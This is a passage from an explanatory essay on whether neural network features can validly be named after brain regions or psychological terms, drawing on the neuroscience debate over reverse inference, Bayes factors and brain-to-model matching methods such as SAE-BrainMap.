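# Naming neural network features after brain regions and other outside references: when the borrowed label is valid

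## How a model feature gets its name from something outside the model

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One way is to compare part of the network with something scientists have already described, most often a region of the human brain, and borrow its name. If a component of an image model is active for the same photographs as the brain's "face area", researchers may call it a face feature. They have also borrowed names from protein databases and lists of emotions. It matters whether these names are right because people rely on them, for instance when they check a model for dangerous behaviour by watching which named features are active.

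### Features and their missing names

A layer's activity at one moment is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A unit that is strongly active for several unrelated things is called polysemantic. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that such units are widespread. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more things than it has units, so it stores each thing as a direction, a particular mixture of many units, and the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis because polysemantic units can also arise in networks that have more units than they need.

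Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or directions in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one thing the network represents. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give examples ranging from edges and ears in image models to the Golden Gate Bridge and gender bias. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than most. They require that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept, and that changing this activity also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They warn that many features found with the standard tool may fail the second, causal requirement.

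That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained SAEs on image models in the following way. Write a for a layer's activity on one picture. The SAE multiplies a by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets every negative value to zero. This gives a much longer list z, sixteen times as long as a, with one entry per feature. The SAE then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this quantity small:

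‖â − a‖² + α‖z‖₁

Here â is the reconstructed activity, so the squared term measures the reconstruction error. The term with α adds up the entries of z and pushes most of them to zero, so a small number of features account for each picture.

Training produces a dictionary of numbered features, such as feature 8827 in layer 22, and the names are added afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the pictures or sentences on which a feature is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two ways to check such a description. In the first, a language model writes new examples that fit the description, and the researchers test whether the feature is active on them. In the second, the researchers generate one set of text while amplifying the feature and two sets while amplifying random features, and a judge model has to pick the set that fits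 the description.

Such checks can catch a bad description, but the description still starts from someone's interpretation of examples. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) points out that even work that starts without a theory relies heavily on a human observer's interpretations, and that automated methods make assumptions too.

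An outside reference is attractive because it could provide a check that does not depend on the researcher's own reading. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, objects that directions found with text labels "can lack external grounding" and proposes human brain activity as a coordinate system instead. Mao and colleagues add that we understand the brain much better than we understand deep networks. That may be true in general, but it would also have to be true of the particular regions whose names they borrow.

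### What a brain scan measures

Researchers identified most of those regions with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons with a delay of several seconds. It divides the brain into small blocks, or voxels, and records a response for each. Each voxel contains a large number of neurons, so its response reflects their combined activity. A region of interest (ROI) is a group of voxels that researchers treat as a unit.

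A category-selective region of the visual cortex responds more to one category of stimuli than to others. Researchers usually find such a region with a functional localizer, a standard contrast of two sets of stimuli. In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025), for example, three participants looked at pictures of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. The researchers picked out the voxels that responded more to faces than to the other categories together, and kept the clusters that fell inside outlines derived from an earlier group of people. One of the resulting regions is the fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the brain.

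### Three ways to borrow a label

The most direct way to name a model feature after a brain region is to give the brain and the model the same inputs and match their responses. Mao and colleagues took photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner, ran them through image models, and scored how similarly each SAE feature and each voxel responded across the photographs. They then examined the features that best matched the brain's regions of interest (ROIs) for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food, and concluded that these features "perform functions corresponding to their associated ROIs". The practice has since spread to multimodal language models, which handle several kinds of input besides text. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) links SAE features of these models to 1,000 patches of cortex.

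A researcher can also run the localizer on the model. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, using their own model, Topo-Omni, and videos from a human localizer. By contrasting faces with objects, they identified 339 units. Across ten stimulus categories, the average response of these units correlated at 0.88 with that of the human FFA, and the researchers present the cluster as the FFA's counterpart. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, ran a standard localizer on 35 networks. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies the method to language models.

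Other studies borrow only a field's vocabulary. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) listed eight functions inspired by cognitive science, including retrieval, logical reasoning and decision-making. A language model broke test questions into smaller ones and tagged each with a function, and human annotators checked the tags. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the tag from the activity of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and named heads after the functions for which they mattered most. They used no brain data. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over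 the stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and named the resulting direction after the emotion.

### The argument behind the name

All of these studies rest on much the same inference. For a feature f and a brain region r it runs:

1. Feature f responds like region r (the match premise).
2. Region r has function F (the label premise).
3. Things that respond alike have the same function (the bridge premise).
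4. So feature f has function F.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one premise. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers test the match premise by comparing responses, and the result holds for the inputs tested. The label premise is a neuroscience claim that no experiment on the model can settle. The bridge premise is a general claim about two different kinds of system, brains and neural networks.

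The premises depend somewhat on how the label is borrowed. For a localizer, the match premise may claim only that the model's units prefer the same set of stimuli as the brain region does, which is a weaker claim than that they respond like the region to each picture. When a study borrows only vocabulary, an entry in a field's list of mental processes takes the place of the region. For example, if a head is active on questions tagged "logical reasoning", the label premise becomes the claim that "logical reasoning" names one distinct process. The list of mental processes that a field assumes to exist is called its cognitive ontology, and a study that borrows a word from it also accepts the whole list.

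The promised independent check therefore covers little beyond the match premise. A formula can compute how similar two responses are, but it cannot supply the word "face". In Andric's study, for example, the analysis of the brain recordings produced twenty axes that, like the entries in an SAE's dictionary, had no names. Andric named them after the word properties most strongly associated with them, such as how common a word is or whether it refers to something animate.

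### Naming a feature and reading it

Naming a feature and using that name to interpret what the model is doing are separate inferences, though people often treat them as one. Researchers usually name a feature once, based on many inputs, and conclude something general about it, such as that it is a face feature. Later, each time they see the face feature active, they may infer that the model is processing a face at that moment. Only this second inference is reverse inference in the strict sense, which means concluding that a mental process is under way because a region or feature linked to it is active. The term comes from brain imaging, where Russell Poldrack criticised the habit in 2006. Vilas and colleagues cite his critique among the lessons that neuroscience holds for interpretability.

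A feature can have a reasonable name and still mislead someone who reads its activity by that name. Suppose a feature is active for every face, and more strongly for faces than for anything else, but also responds to clocks and the fronts of cars. "Face feature" is a reasonable name for it, but the feature will also be active on a photograph of parked cars with no people in it, and anyone who concludes that the photograph contains a face will be wrong. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example from language models, where someone who saw the feature active and concluded that the text was about coffee could be badly wrong. A wrong name does more damage, because it undermines every reading that uses it, however cleanly the feature switches on and off.

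### What "function" can mean

The word "function" appears in the label premise, the bridge premise and the conclusion, and it has several meanings. It can mean what an element responds to, which is the inputs that raise its activity. It can mean what the element carries information about, which is anything an observer could infer from its activity. It can also mean the element's causal role, which is its effect on the output. Researchers find the causal role by changing the element and observing what follows.

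*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows that a state can easily carry information about something. By the loosest standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge carries information about the edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture at the same time. A state can even hold information that would help the system, in a format that later stages could easily process, without any later stage using it.

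What a feature responds to, what information it carries and what it causes can be quite different. In an invented example, feature 512 belongs to a network that writes captions for photographs. It is active when a photograph contains a human face and inactive otherwise. Its activity also grows with the size of the face in the frame, so an observer could use it to estimate how far away the photographer stood. When a researcher switches it off, the captions still mention people, smiles and beards, because other features supply those words, but the phrase "close-up" disappears. The feature therefore responds to faces, carries information about distance, and causes "close-up" to appear in captions. A match with the FFA would have supported the name "face feature" but would not have revealed the feature's effect on the captions.

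In real models, the text that activates a feature can also differ from the text the feature promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its direction most points towards in the model's vocabulary. An input score measured how many of the tokens that most activate the feature are on that list. An output score measured how much amplifying the feature makes tokens on the list more likely in the model's output. Features rarely scored high on both. Feature 8827, whose list consists of forms of "hair", scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output. No word for hair was among the tokens that activated it most, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair. The input score is a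 narrow measure, since it would also be 0 for a feature that is active on the words leading up to "hair". Even so, a person who named 8827 from its most activating tokens alone could easily have missed what it does. Input scores were high mostly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, so a match in an early layer is weak evidence about what the model will produce.

In image models, the gap between a feature's label and its role can be smaller. In *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used localizer pictures to find face-preferring units in a model trained without category labels, then silenced them. The model got worse at recognising dog breeds, among other categories that depend on facial features. "Face" describes that role reasonably well, though someone reading the label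 is unlikely to have predicted it. The test pictures came from ImageNet, which has no categories for individual people, so the experiment could not show whether the same units help to tell one person from another.

If "function" means response, the bridge premise is true by definition, and the conclusion adds only a word to the match premise. If it means causal role, the bridge premise is a substantial claim that could well be false, and the label premise then needs evidence about what the brain region does, for example from patients with damage to it. The argument fails if the meaning changes partway through. Mao and colleagues support their statement about function with the five pictures that most activated each chosen feature, which are evidence about response. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), showing a causal role requires intervening on the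 feature and measuring what changes in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion directions. Adding the "blissful" direction at the words describing an activity raised that activity in the model's stated preferences, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it.

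## Reverse inference in brain imaging

A brain region usually gets its name from the tasks that activate it. Reverse inference is the step from a region's activity back to the process it is named for, and neuroscientists and philosophers have argued since 2006 about when it is sound. Their arguments bear on the label premise because they concern how much evidence supports a region's name. They apply equally to inferring what a model is doing from the names of its active features.

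In most imaging experiments, researchers pick a mental process, give people a task that should engage it, and record which regions respond more than they do in a control task. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022), call this forward inference, from process to activity. It gives the probability that a region is active, given that the process is under way. Someone interpreting a new scan needs the probability that the process is under way, given that the region is active, which can be very different.

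### The fallacy and what survives of it

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of reasoning with these steps:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. So people use process X in task A.

In one of Poldrack's examples, people playing an economic game could punish partners who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, was active when the punishment was effective. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, the researchers concluded that punishing cheaters is rewarding. Another team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack added that nearly every imaging paper,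 including Poldrack's own, explains some unexpected patch of activity this way.

Reverse inference also appeared in newspapers. Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote claims from 2007 about how voters' brains responded to American presidential candidates. Pictures of Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the writers linked to empathy. People who disliked John Edwards showed more activity in the insula when they saw him, which the writers called disgust.

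The pattern affirms the consequent. Even if region Z is always active when process X is under way, activity in Z does not prove that X is under way, because something else may have produced it. The inference would be valid if Z were active when, and only when, X was under way, but hardly any region is known to meet that condition.

Poldrack still saw some value in the inference. Scientists often reason from an observation to a possible explanation, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, and they could not discover much without it. The useful question is how much an observation of activity should raise one's confidence in a possible explanation. Poldrack illustrates this with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30% of days, and it never rains without clouds. Someone who sees clouds cannot deduce that it will rain, but should raise the probability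 of rain from 0.2 to 0.67.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. For process X and activity in region Z:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the process is under way before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is easier to use with odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

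posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The ratio at the end is the Bayes factor, the number by which the activity multiplies the odds that the process is under way. If a region is active in 90% of reading tasks and 90% of other tasks, the ratio is 1, and its activity doesn't change the odds that the person is reading. The inference therefore depends on the region's selectivity, or how much more it responds to one process than to all others.

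Poldrack also pointed out that psychologists run the same risk when they infer a mental process from behaviour, since a slow response or a wrong answer can have several mental causes. The risk has practical consequences when people act on the inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), which deals with social uses of brain data, gives the example of a brain pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Someone who later finds the pattern in a scan can conclude that the person is anxious only if other mental states do not also produce it.

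### Broca's area as a worked example

To quantify the argument, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. The test case was Broca's area, a region in the left inferior frontal cortex that textbooks connect with language. Poldrack placed a cube 20 mm wide around a point that earlier work had found active when people process the sounds and meanings of words, and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it.

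| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, a rate of 0.19, and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, a rate of 0.085. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By a convention that Poldrack takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything above 10 is strong. So activity in this region, which is famous for its link to language, is weak evidence of language processing.

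With a factor of 2.3, the posterior probability still depends on the prior. If someone thinks a task is as likely to involve language as not, their prior is 0.5. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the activity raises them to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. With a prior of 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the posterior is only about 0.20. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would require a factor of 81. Low priors are normal in this kind of work, because people mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process in question.

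The same table shows that an inactive region reveals little. The cube was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, which gives a factor of about 0.88. That would lower a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.47. One reason the effect is so small is that many comparisons in the database were built to cancel out most of what a task involves. Another is that published lists of active locations omit whatever fell below the study's statistical threshold.

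Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different sizes around the same point. The factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. Smaller regions were more selective, presumably because larger ones include neighbouring tissue that does other things. The 4 mm cube also contains far fewer reported activations, so its factor is less certain. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which puts its factor between 1.7 and 2.3, well below the 4.5 for the smallest cube.

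These figures depend on how BrainMap's staff sorted the experiments. "Language" was a single broad category, while researchers usually want to infer a much narrower process, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. Poldrack therefore thought that strong reverse inferences would require a more detailed cognitive ontology.

A researcher can improve the inference by using other evidence to raise the prior. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people considering moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas were personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. Several brain regions responded differently to these than to impersonal dilemmas, and the team inferred that the personal ones engaged emotion. Activity in those regions might have had other causes. But in personal dilemmas, people took longer to judge the harmful act appropriate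 than to judge it inappropriate, while impersonal dilemmas showed the opposite pattern. The team read the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If that reading is plausible, it raises the prior for emotion, and the inference depends less on the scan.

### Defences of reverse inference

Several philosophers and psychologists thought the field had overreacted to this critique. Their replies are easier to judge if we consider what the inference is for. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which suggests a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept it. Poldrack's figures count heavily against the strong form, but a factor of 2.3 may be enough to decide which experiment to run next.

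In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf makes a different distinction, between predictive and functional reverse inference. In a predictive inference, one concludes only that activity in a region indicates a process with some probability. In a functional inference, one also concludes that the activity indicates the process because the region's function is to carry it out. Weiskopf compares the predictive kind to a biomarker in medicine, which can reveal a disease without causing it. Suppose region A carries out a process and always activates region B. Activity in B then predicts the process as well as activity in A does, even though B does not carry it out. The claim that a model's feature performs the function of a brain region is functional, so evidence of reliable prediction is not enough to establish it.

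Poldrack compared the activity expected under process X with the activity expected under everything else. In a 2014 defence of reverse inference, Edouard Machery proposes comparing X with one named rival, Y, and asking only which of them the activity Z favours, as measured by the ratio P(Z | X) / P(Z | Y). In an invented example, a region is active in 40% of tasks that involve fear, 10% of tasks that involve surprise and 40% of all other tasks. Its activity is poor evidence for fear in general, but it favours fear over surprise by a factor of 4. The scan therefore helps to choose between two theories if they differ on whether a task involves fear or surprise.

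This deals with the complaint about selectivity and needs no prior. It does need reliable activation rates for both rivals and a good reason to think one of them is right. If the task involves neither fear nor surprise, the activity still favours fear over surprise by a factor of 4. The method is much more useful to a psychologist comparing two worked-out theories than to someone trying to interpret an unexpected patch of activity.

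Florian Hutzler, also in 2014, defended reverse inference by holding the task fixed. Poldrack had already noted that the prior should depend on the task, but the Broca's area calculation compared language with every other kind of experiment in the database. People judging whether two words rhyme are not feeling pain or planning a reach, so the region's response to pain and reaching is irrelevant. A region that is unselective across all of psychology may therefore be quite selective among the few processes that the task leaves possible. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, build context into their method for a similar reason. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus may reflect one process when people are understanding language and another when they are regulating an emotion or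 holding back a response.

Hutzler's approach corrects both the prior and the comparison group. It requires earlier data from the same kind of task, in which researchers know independently whether the process was occurring. The result holds for that task but may not carry over to a new one. This makes the approach less useful, since people often turn to reverse inference because a task is new and they do not know which processes it involves.

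Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson accept that single regions may be unselective and propose inferring mental processes from networks instead, as Poldrack had also suggested. A network of regions that act together could be tied to one process even when each region takes part in many. Researchers have to check case by case whether networks are more selective. The psychologist Michael Anderson has objected that networks may also serve many purposes, in which case inferences from them would face the same problem.

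In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish inferences based on the location of brain activity from those based on its pattern. Their example of the location-based kind is the use of mirror neuron activity to support a theory of how people understand each other's mental states. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. In the pattern-based kind, a computer program learns to distinguish mental states by the relative activity of many voxels.

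Weiskopf describes a well-known study in which Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong scanned people looking at stripes tilted to the left or right, and trained a classifier to identify the tilt from voxels in the early visual areas. When people were then shown both sets of stripes superimposed and asked to attend to one, the classifier could identify which one. The location of the activity alone could not have shown this, because both sets of stripes activate the same areas.

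Patterns can also be more selective for pain than any single region. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) tested a pattern called the neurologic pain signature on 18 studies of 15 people each, six that caused pain and twelve that involved cognitive control or negative emotion. The signature correctly identified 73% of the pain cases and rejected 92% of the rest. Those rates imply a Bayes factor of about 9, four times that of Poldrack's cube. This figure applies only to the alternatives tested, which did not include hunger or itching.

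Weiskopf, however, doubts that patterns solve the problem. A classifier will use any difference, anywhere in the brain, that separates the labelled conditions, and its success doesn't show which activity causes what. The results can also be unstable. On this view, pattern decoding is a good way to make predictive inferences, but Del Pinal and Nathan need something more to make functional ones. The objection seems right to that extent, though reliable predictions are still useful when prediction is the goal.

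### Is the cingulate cortex selective for pain?

A dispute in 2015 and 2016 tested whether a large enough database could fix the weakness of reverse inference. It concerned the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active in many experiments. Researchers had credited it with detecting conflict between responses, exerting executive control, detecting whatever is important (often called salience), and processing pain.

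Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, agreed with Poldrack's critique and tried to meet it. They argued that the rival accounts all rested on forward inference. They used Neurosynth, an automated database that links the locations of activity in published studies, 10,903 of them at the time, to the words those studies use. They confirmed that pain, executive control, conflict and salience all activate the region. They then tested the reverse inference, from activity to the word, at eight evenly spaced points along the region. At seven of them, activity was a statistically reliable sign that a study used the word "pain". "Conflict" reached the same standard at one point, and "executive" and "salience" at none. The evidence for pain was about as strong as the evidence for memory in the hippocampus, a link that few neuroscientists dispute.

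They also offered an explanation for the earlier confusion. In studies that mention the dACC, they found that reported activity peaked just above it, in an area that helps control movement. Some of the functions credited to the dACC might therefore belong to that area.

Tal Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, replied within days in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). Yarkoni accepted that parts of the region respond preferentially in studies of pain, and had often used this example in talks. Yarkoni also admitted to having once misplaced the dACC label. But Yarkoni objected to the word "selective" and to the statistics behind it. Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared Z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that a link exists, not how strong it is. A weak link can have a high Z-score if enough studies bear on it.

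A second post, Yarkoni (2015), *Still not selective*, showed how much the posterior depended on the prior. The word "pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth, but the database's website displays probabilities as if every word occurred in half of them, so that rare and common words are easier to compare. On that assumption, the posterior for pain is about 70% to 90% in the regions most closely tied to it. With the true frequency, it is at most about 20% anywhere in the brain and at most 10% in most of the dACC.

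These figures describe the same evidence. A posterior of 85% from a prior of 50% means a Bayes factor of about 5.7, and applying that factor to a prior of 3.5% gives 17%. The word "motor" occurs in about 18% of the studies, so even if activity in the dACC carried no information about movement, the posterior for "motor" would be 18%, still higher than the 17% for "pain". In fact, Yarkoni found that the posterior for "motor" was higher than that for "pain" throughout the region.

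Another weakness was that Lieberman and Eisenberger mainly compared pain with only three other groups of words, though Neurosynth covers more than 3,000 words. They left out fear, value learning and the control of bodily states such as heart rate, which other researchers had connected with the dACC. They did check which psychological word scored highest at each of eight points, and "pain" came first at six, but they were still ranking Z-scores. When Yarkoni compared pain with other topics directly, the dACC was active significantly more often for pain than for emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than for salience, fear or bodily control. Such comparisons use only the few hundred studies that mention exactly one of the two words, so they could have missed a real difference.

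Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that by selectivity they had meant only that pain is a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest. This claim is reasonable, and close to the comparison with named rivals that Machery defends. But it doesn't justify concluding from dACC activity that a person is in pain. Yarkoni noted that the two had made a similar inference in 2003, when they found brain activity in people who felt excluded from a group and concluded that social and physical pain share a mechanism. That activity lay outside the dACC as they later defined it, at a spot where Neurosynth shows no significant link with pain.

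Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, published a reply, *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), in the same journal as the original paper. They chose one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. They took the first 240 of the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of that point and sorted them by topic, using their titles and abstracts. Of these, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and a fifth were about social or emotional processes. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) gives the shares for some narrower topics: 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

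The 12% is less damaging to Lieberman and Eisenberger than it looks. If 3.5% of all studies are about pain, and 12% of those that activate this point are, then activity there raises the odds that a study is about pain nearly fourfold. This estimate is rough because one percentage comes from counting words and the other from topics sorted by hand. Still, both sides seem to have been partly right. Activity at this point is stronger evidence of pain than activity in Broca's area is of language, but a person who inferred pain from it would still be wrong about seven times in eight.

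More studies of the same kind would not have settled the argument. Neurosynth can estimate a Bayes factor, but its priors reflect what researchers choose to scan, and nobody knows how often people process pain in ordinary life. Its words are also not the same as mental processes. A paper may use "salience" in several senses, and some papers call the dACC by another name. Pain is easy to produce in a scanner with a heated plate on the arm, while photographs meant to frighten people rarely have a strong effect. Even if the region served pain and emotion equally, pain would activate it more often. Wager and colleagues add that the dACC contains about 550 million neurons and that in single-cell recordings only a small minority respond to pain. There may be no one-word description of the whole region.

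The role of the anterior mid-cingulate cortex is still under study. Yao, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (2025), scanned 23 healthy adults while they faced a threat of electric shock, did a cognitive control task and felt painful heat. They wanted to see whether one process, choosing a response to present or expected harm or error, explains the region's role in all three. They describe the evidence for this idea as limited. Anyone who matched a model's feature to this region could call it a pain, conflict or control feature and cite published work for each label.

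### How well large decoders do

Some researchers train a program, called a decoder, on scans from many experiments and test whether it can identify the mental processes in experiments it wasn't trained on. Poldrack recommended formal tests of this kind in 2011. These tests address the original complaint because failure on new studies shows that a decoder's inferences are unreliable.

Neurosynth can serve as a decoder, and so can a model that Rubin and colleagues built from 11,406 of its studies. Their program found 200 topics, each pairing a cluster of words with a location in the brain. About half of the topics were clearly interpretable, including one that linked face perception to the fusiform face area. A user can specify the task, which shifts the model's priors, as Hutzler's defence requires.

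In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues used full maps of brain activity, which are much more detailed than published lists of active points. They gathered almost 7,000 maps from 30 studies, covering 837 people and 196 experimental conditions, and tagged each map with terms such as "faces", "places", "words" or "left hand". A first set of classifiers learned to separate closely related conditions, such as faces and places. A second set combined their outputs to decide which terms applied. They trained the system on all but three of the studies, tested it on those three, and repeated this a hundred times with different studies left out.

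They scored each term by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen map where the term applies than to one where it does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decoder nearly always assigned the right terms to new tasks and did better than Neurosynth. It did better on new people from a familiar study than on a new study, which suggests that it had partly learned the details of particular experiments. It did poorly on digits, which few of the studies had used. Most of its terms concerned sights, sounds and movements, and the researchers say that it could not decode higher mental processes.

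Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, used about 50,000 maps from NeuroVault, a public archive. They trained a small neural network on 106 concepts and tested it on a separate collection of about 6,500 maps in which 51 of the concepts occurred. It beat chance for 92% of these concepts. Averaged across concepts, the network ranked a concept in its top ten for 66% of the maps where it belonged, compared with about 9% for random guessing. On shared concepts, the network's AUC was 0.80 against 0.62 for Neurosynth, and 0.81 against 0.54 for the model of Rubin and colleagues. Those two had learned far larger vocabularies and might have done better on a different list of concepts.

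Menuet and colleagues then examined what the network had relied on. It did use activity in the fusiform face area to recognise "face perception" experiments, but it relied mostly on activity related to right-hand movement, because people in these experiments commonly press a button with that hand. It also confused the perception of emotion with the perception of faces, since nearly every experiment on emotion in the archive shows people emotional faces. The researchers expect it would fail on an experiment that conveyed emotion through stories. In a first round of tests, with less complete labels, predictions of "working memory" were no better than chance, partly because the archive's contributors had applied the term to very different comparisons.

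Reverse inference across many studies works for a fair number of processes, and works best for those close to the senses and to movement. The hand example supports Weiskopf's distinction. The network had learned a good predictor of face experiments, but anyone who used it to locate face perception in the brain would have picked the area that moves the right hand.

### The same condition for a model's feature

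For a feature f and a concept C, the Bayes factor is

P(f active | C present) / P(f active | C absent)

Brain researchers have to estimate these rates from whatever experiments other people have run. In a neural network, a researcher can measure them directly by running the network on a large set of inputs, noting which ones contain C, and counting how often f is active on inputs with and without C. No results are missing because they went unpublished, and the researcher can record each feature separately.

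In an invented set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 contain a face. A feature is active on 950 of the photographs with faces and on 180 of the other 9,000. These rates, 0.95 and 0.02, give a Bayes factor of 47.5, well above Jeffreys's threshold for strong evidence. Someone who infers a face whenever the feature is active will be right 84% of the time in this set.

If the other 9,000 photographs were instead pictures of clocks and the fronts of cars, and the feature were active on 40% of them, the factor would be 2.4, about the same as for Broca's area, even though the network and the feature had not changed. A feature is selective relative to a set of inputs, so a factor means little unless the researcher also says what the alternatives were. Lieberman and Eisenberger had this problem when they compared pain with a short list of alternatives. It is easier to handle with a network, because the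 researcher can collect inputs like those the network will receive in use, and can also search for inputs most likely to activate the feature without containing C. The share of the inputs typical of use that contain C also gives the prior, which Neurosynth could not provide. The factor also depends on the cut-off for calling a feature "active", and the researcher can recalculate it at several levels of activity.

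Someone still has to decide which inputs contain C, which is simple for faces and much harder for "reasoning", where people may disagree about what counts. A high factor also supports only the predictive kind of inference, since the feature may respond to something that usually accompanies C, as the decoder did with the right hand. Menuet and colleagues could not have the volunteers in the archive answer again with the other hand, but a researcher with a network can make the equivalent change in an afternoon by editing the faces out of a thousand photographs, leaving the hair, necks and shoulders, and running the photographs through the network again.

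## Matching a feature to a brain region

Mao and colleagues tested the match premise more directly than most researchers have. Their method, SAE-BrainMap, compares single SAE features with single voxels. The matches are stronger than chance would explain, but most are weak, and a feature and a voxel could match this well without representing the same thing.

### How SAE-BrainMap works

The brain data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen, Naselaris and Kay, 2022). Eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes in an fMRI scanner over a year. The plan was to show each person 10,000 photographs three times each, with 9,000 seen only by that person and 1,000 seen by everyone. Four people completed all 40 sessions, and the others completed 30 to 32.

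Mao and colleagues compared these scans with six image models:

1. They trained a separate SAE on each layer of each model. Five of the models are vision transformers with 12 layers. One of these is a version of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, and each of its layers has an SAE with 12,288 units.
2. They ran each person's own photographs through the models and recorded the value of every unit on every photograph.
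3. They rescaled each unit's values to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, to match the brain data, which they had standardised in a similar way.
4. They computed the cosine similarity between every unit and every voxel. For data on this scale, it is essentially the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two things rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.
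5. They assigned to each voxel the unit with the highest similarity.

The voxels came from four early visual areas and five regions named for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. The last step has no minimum score, so every voxel gets a unit even when its best match is poor.

Voxels in early visual areas mostly matched units in lower layers, and voxels in the category-selective regions mostly matched units in higher layers. Random pairings would not produce that order, so the matches do seem to reflect a real correspondence. But the pattern is too broad to show whether a particular unit belongs with faces or with bodies.

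### How strong the matches are

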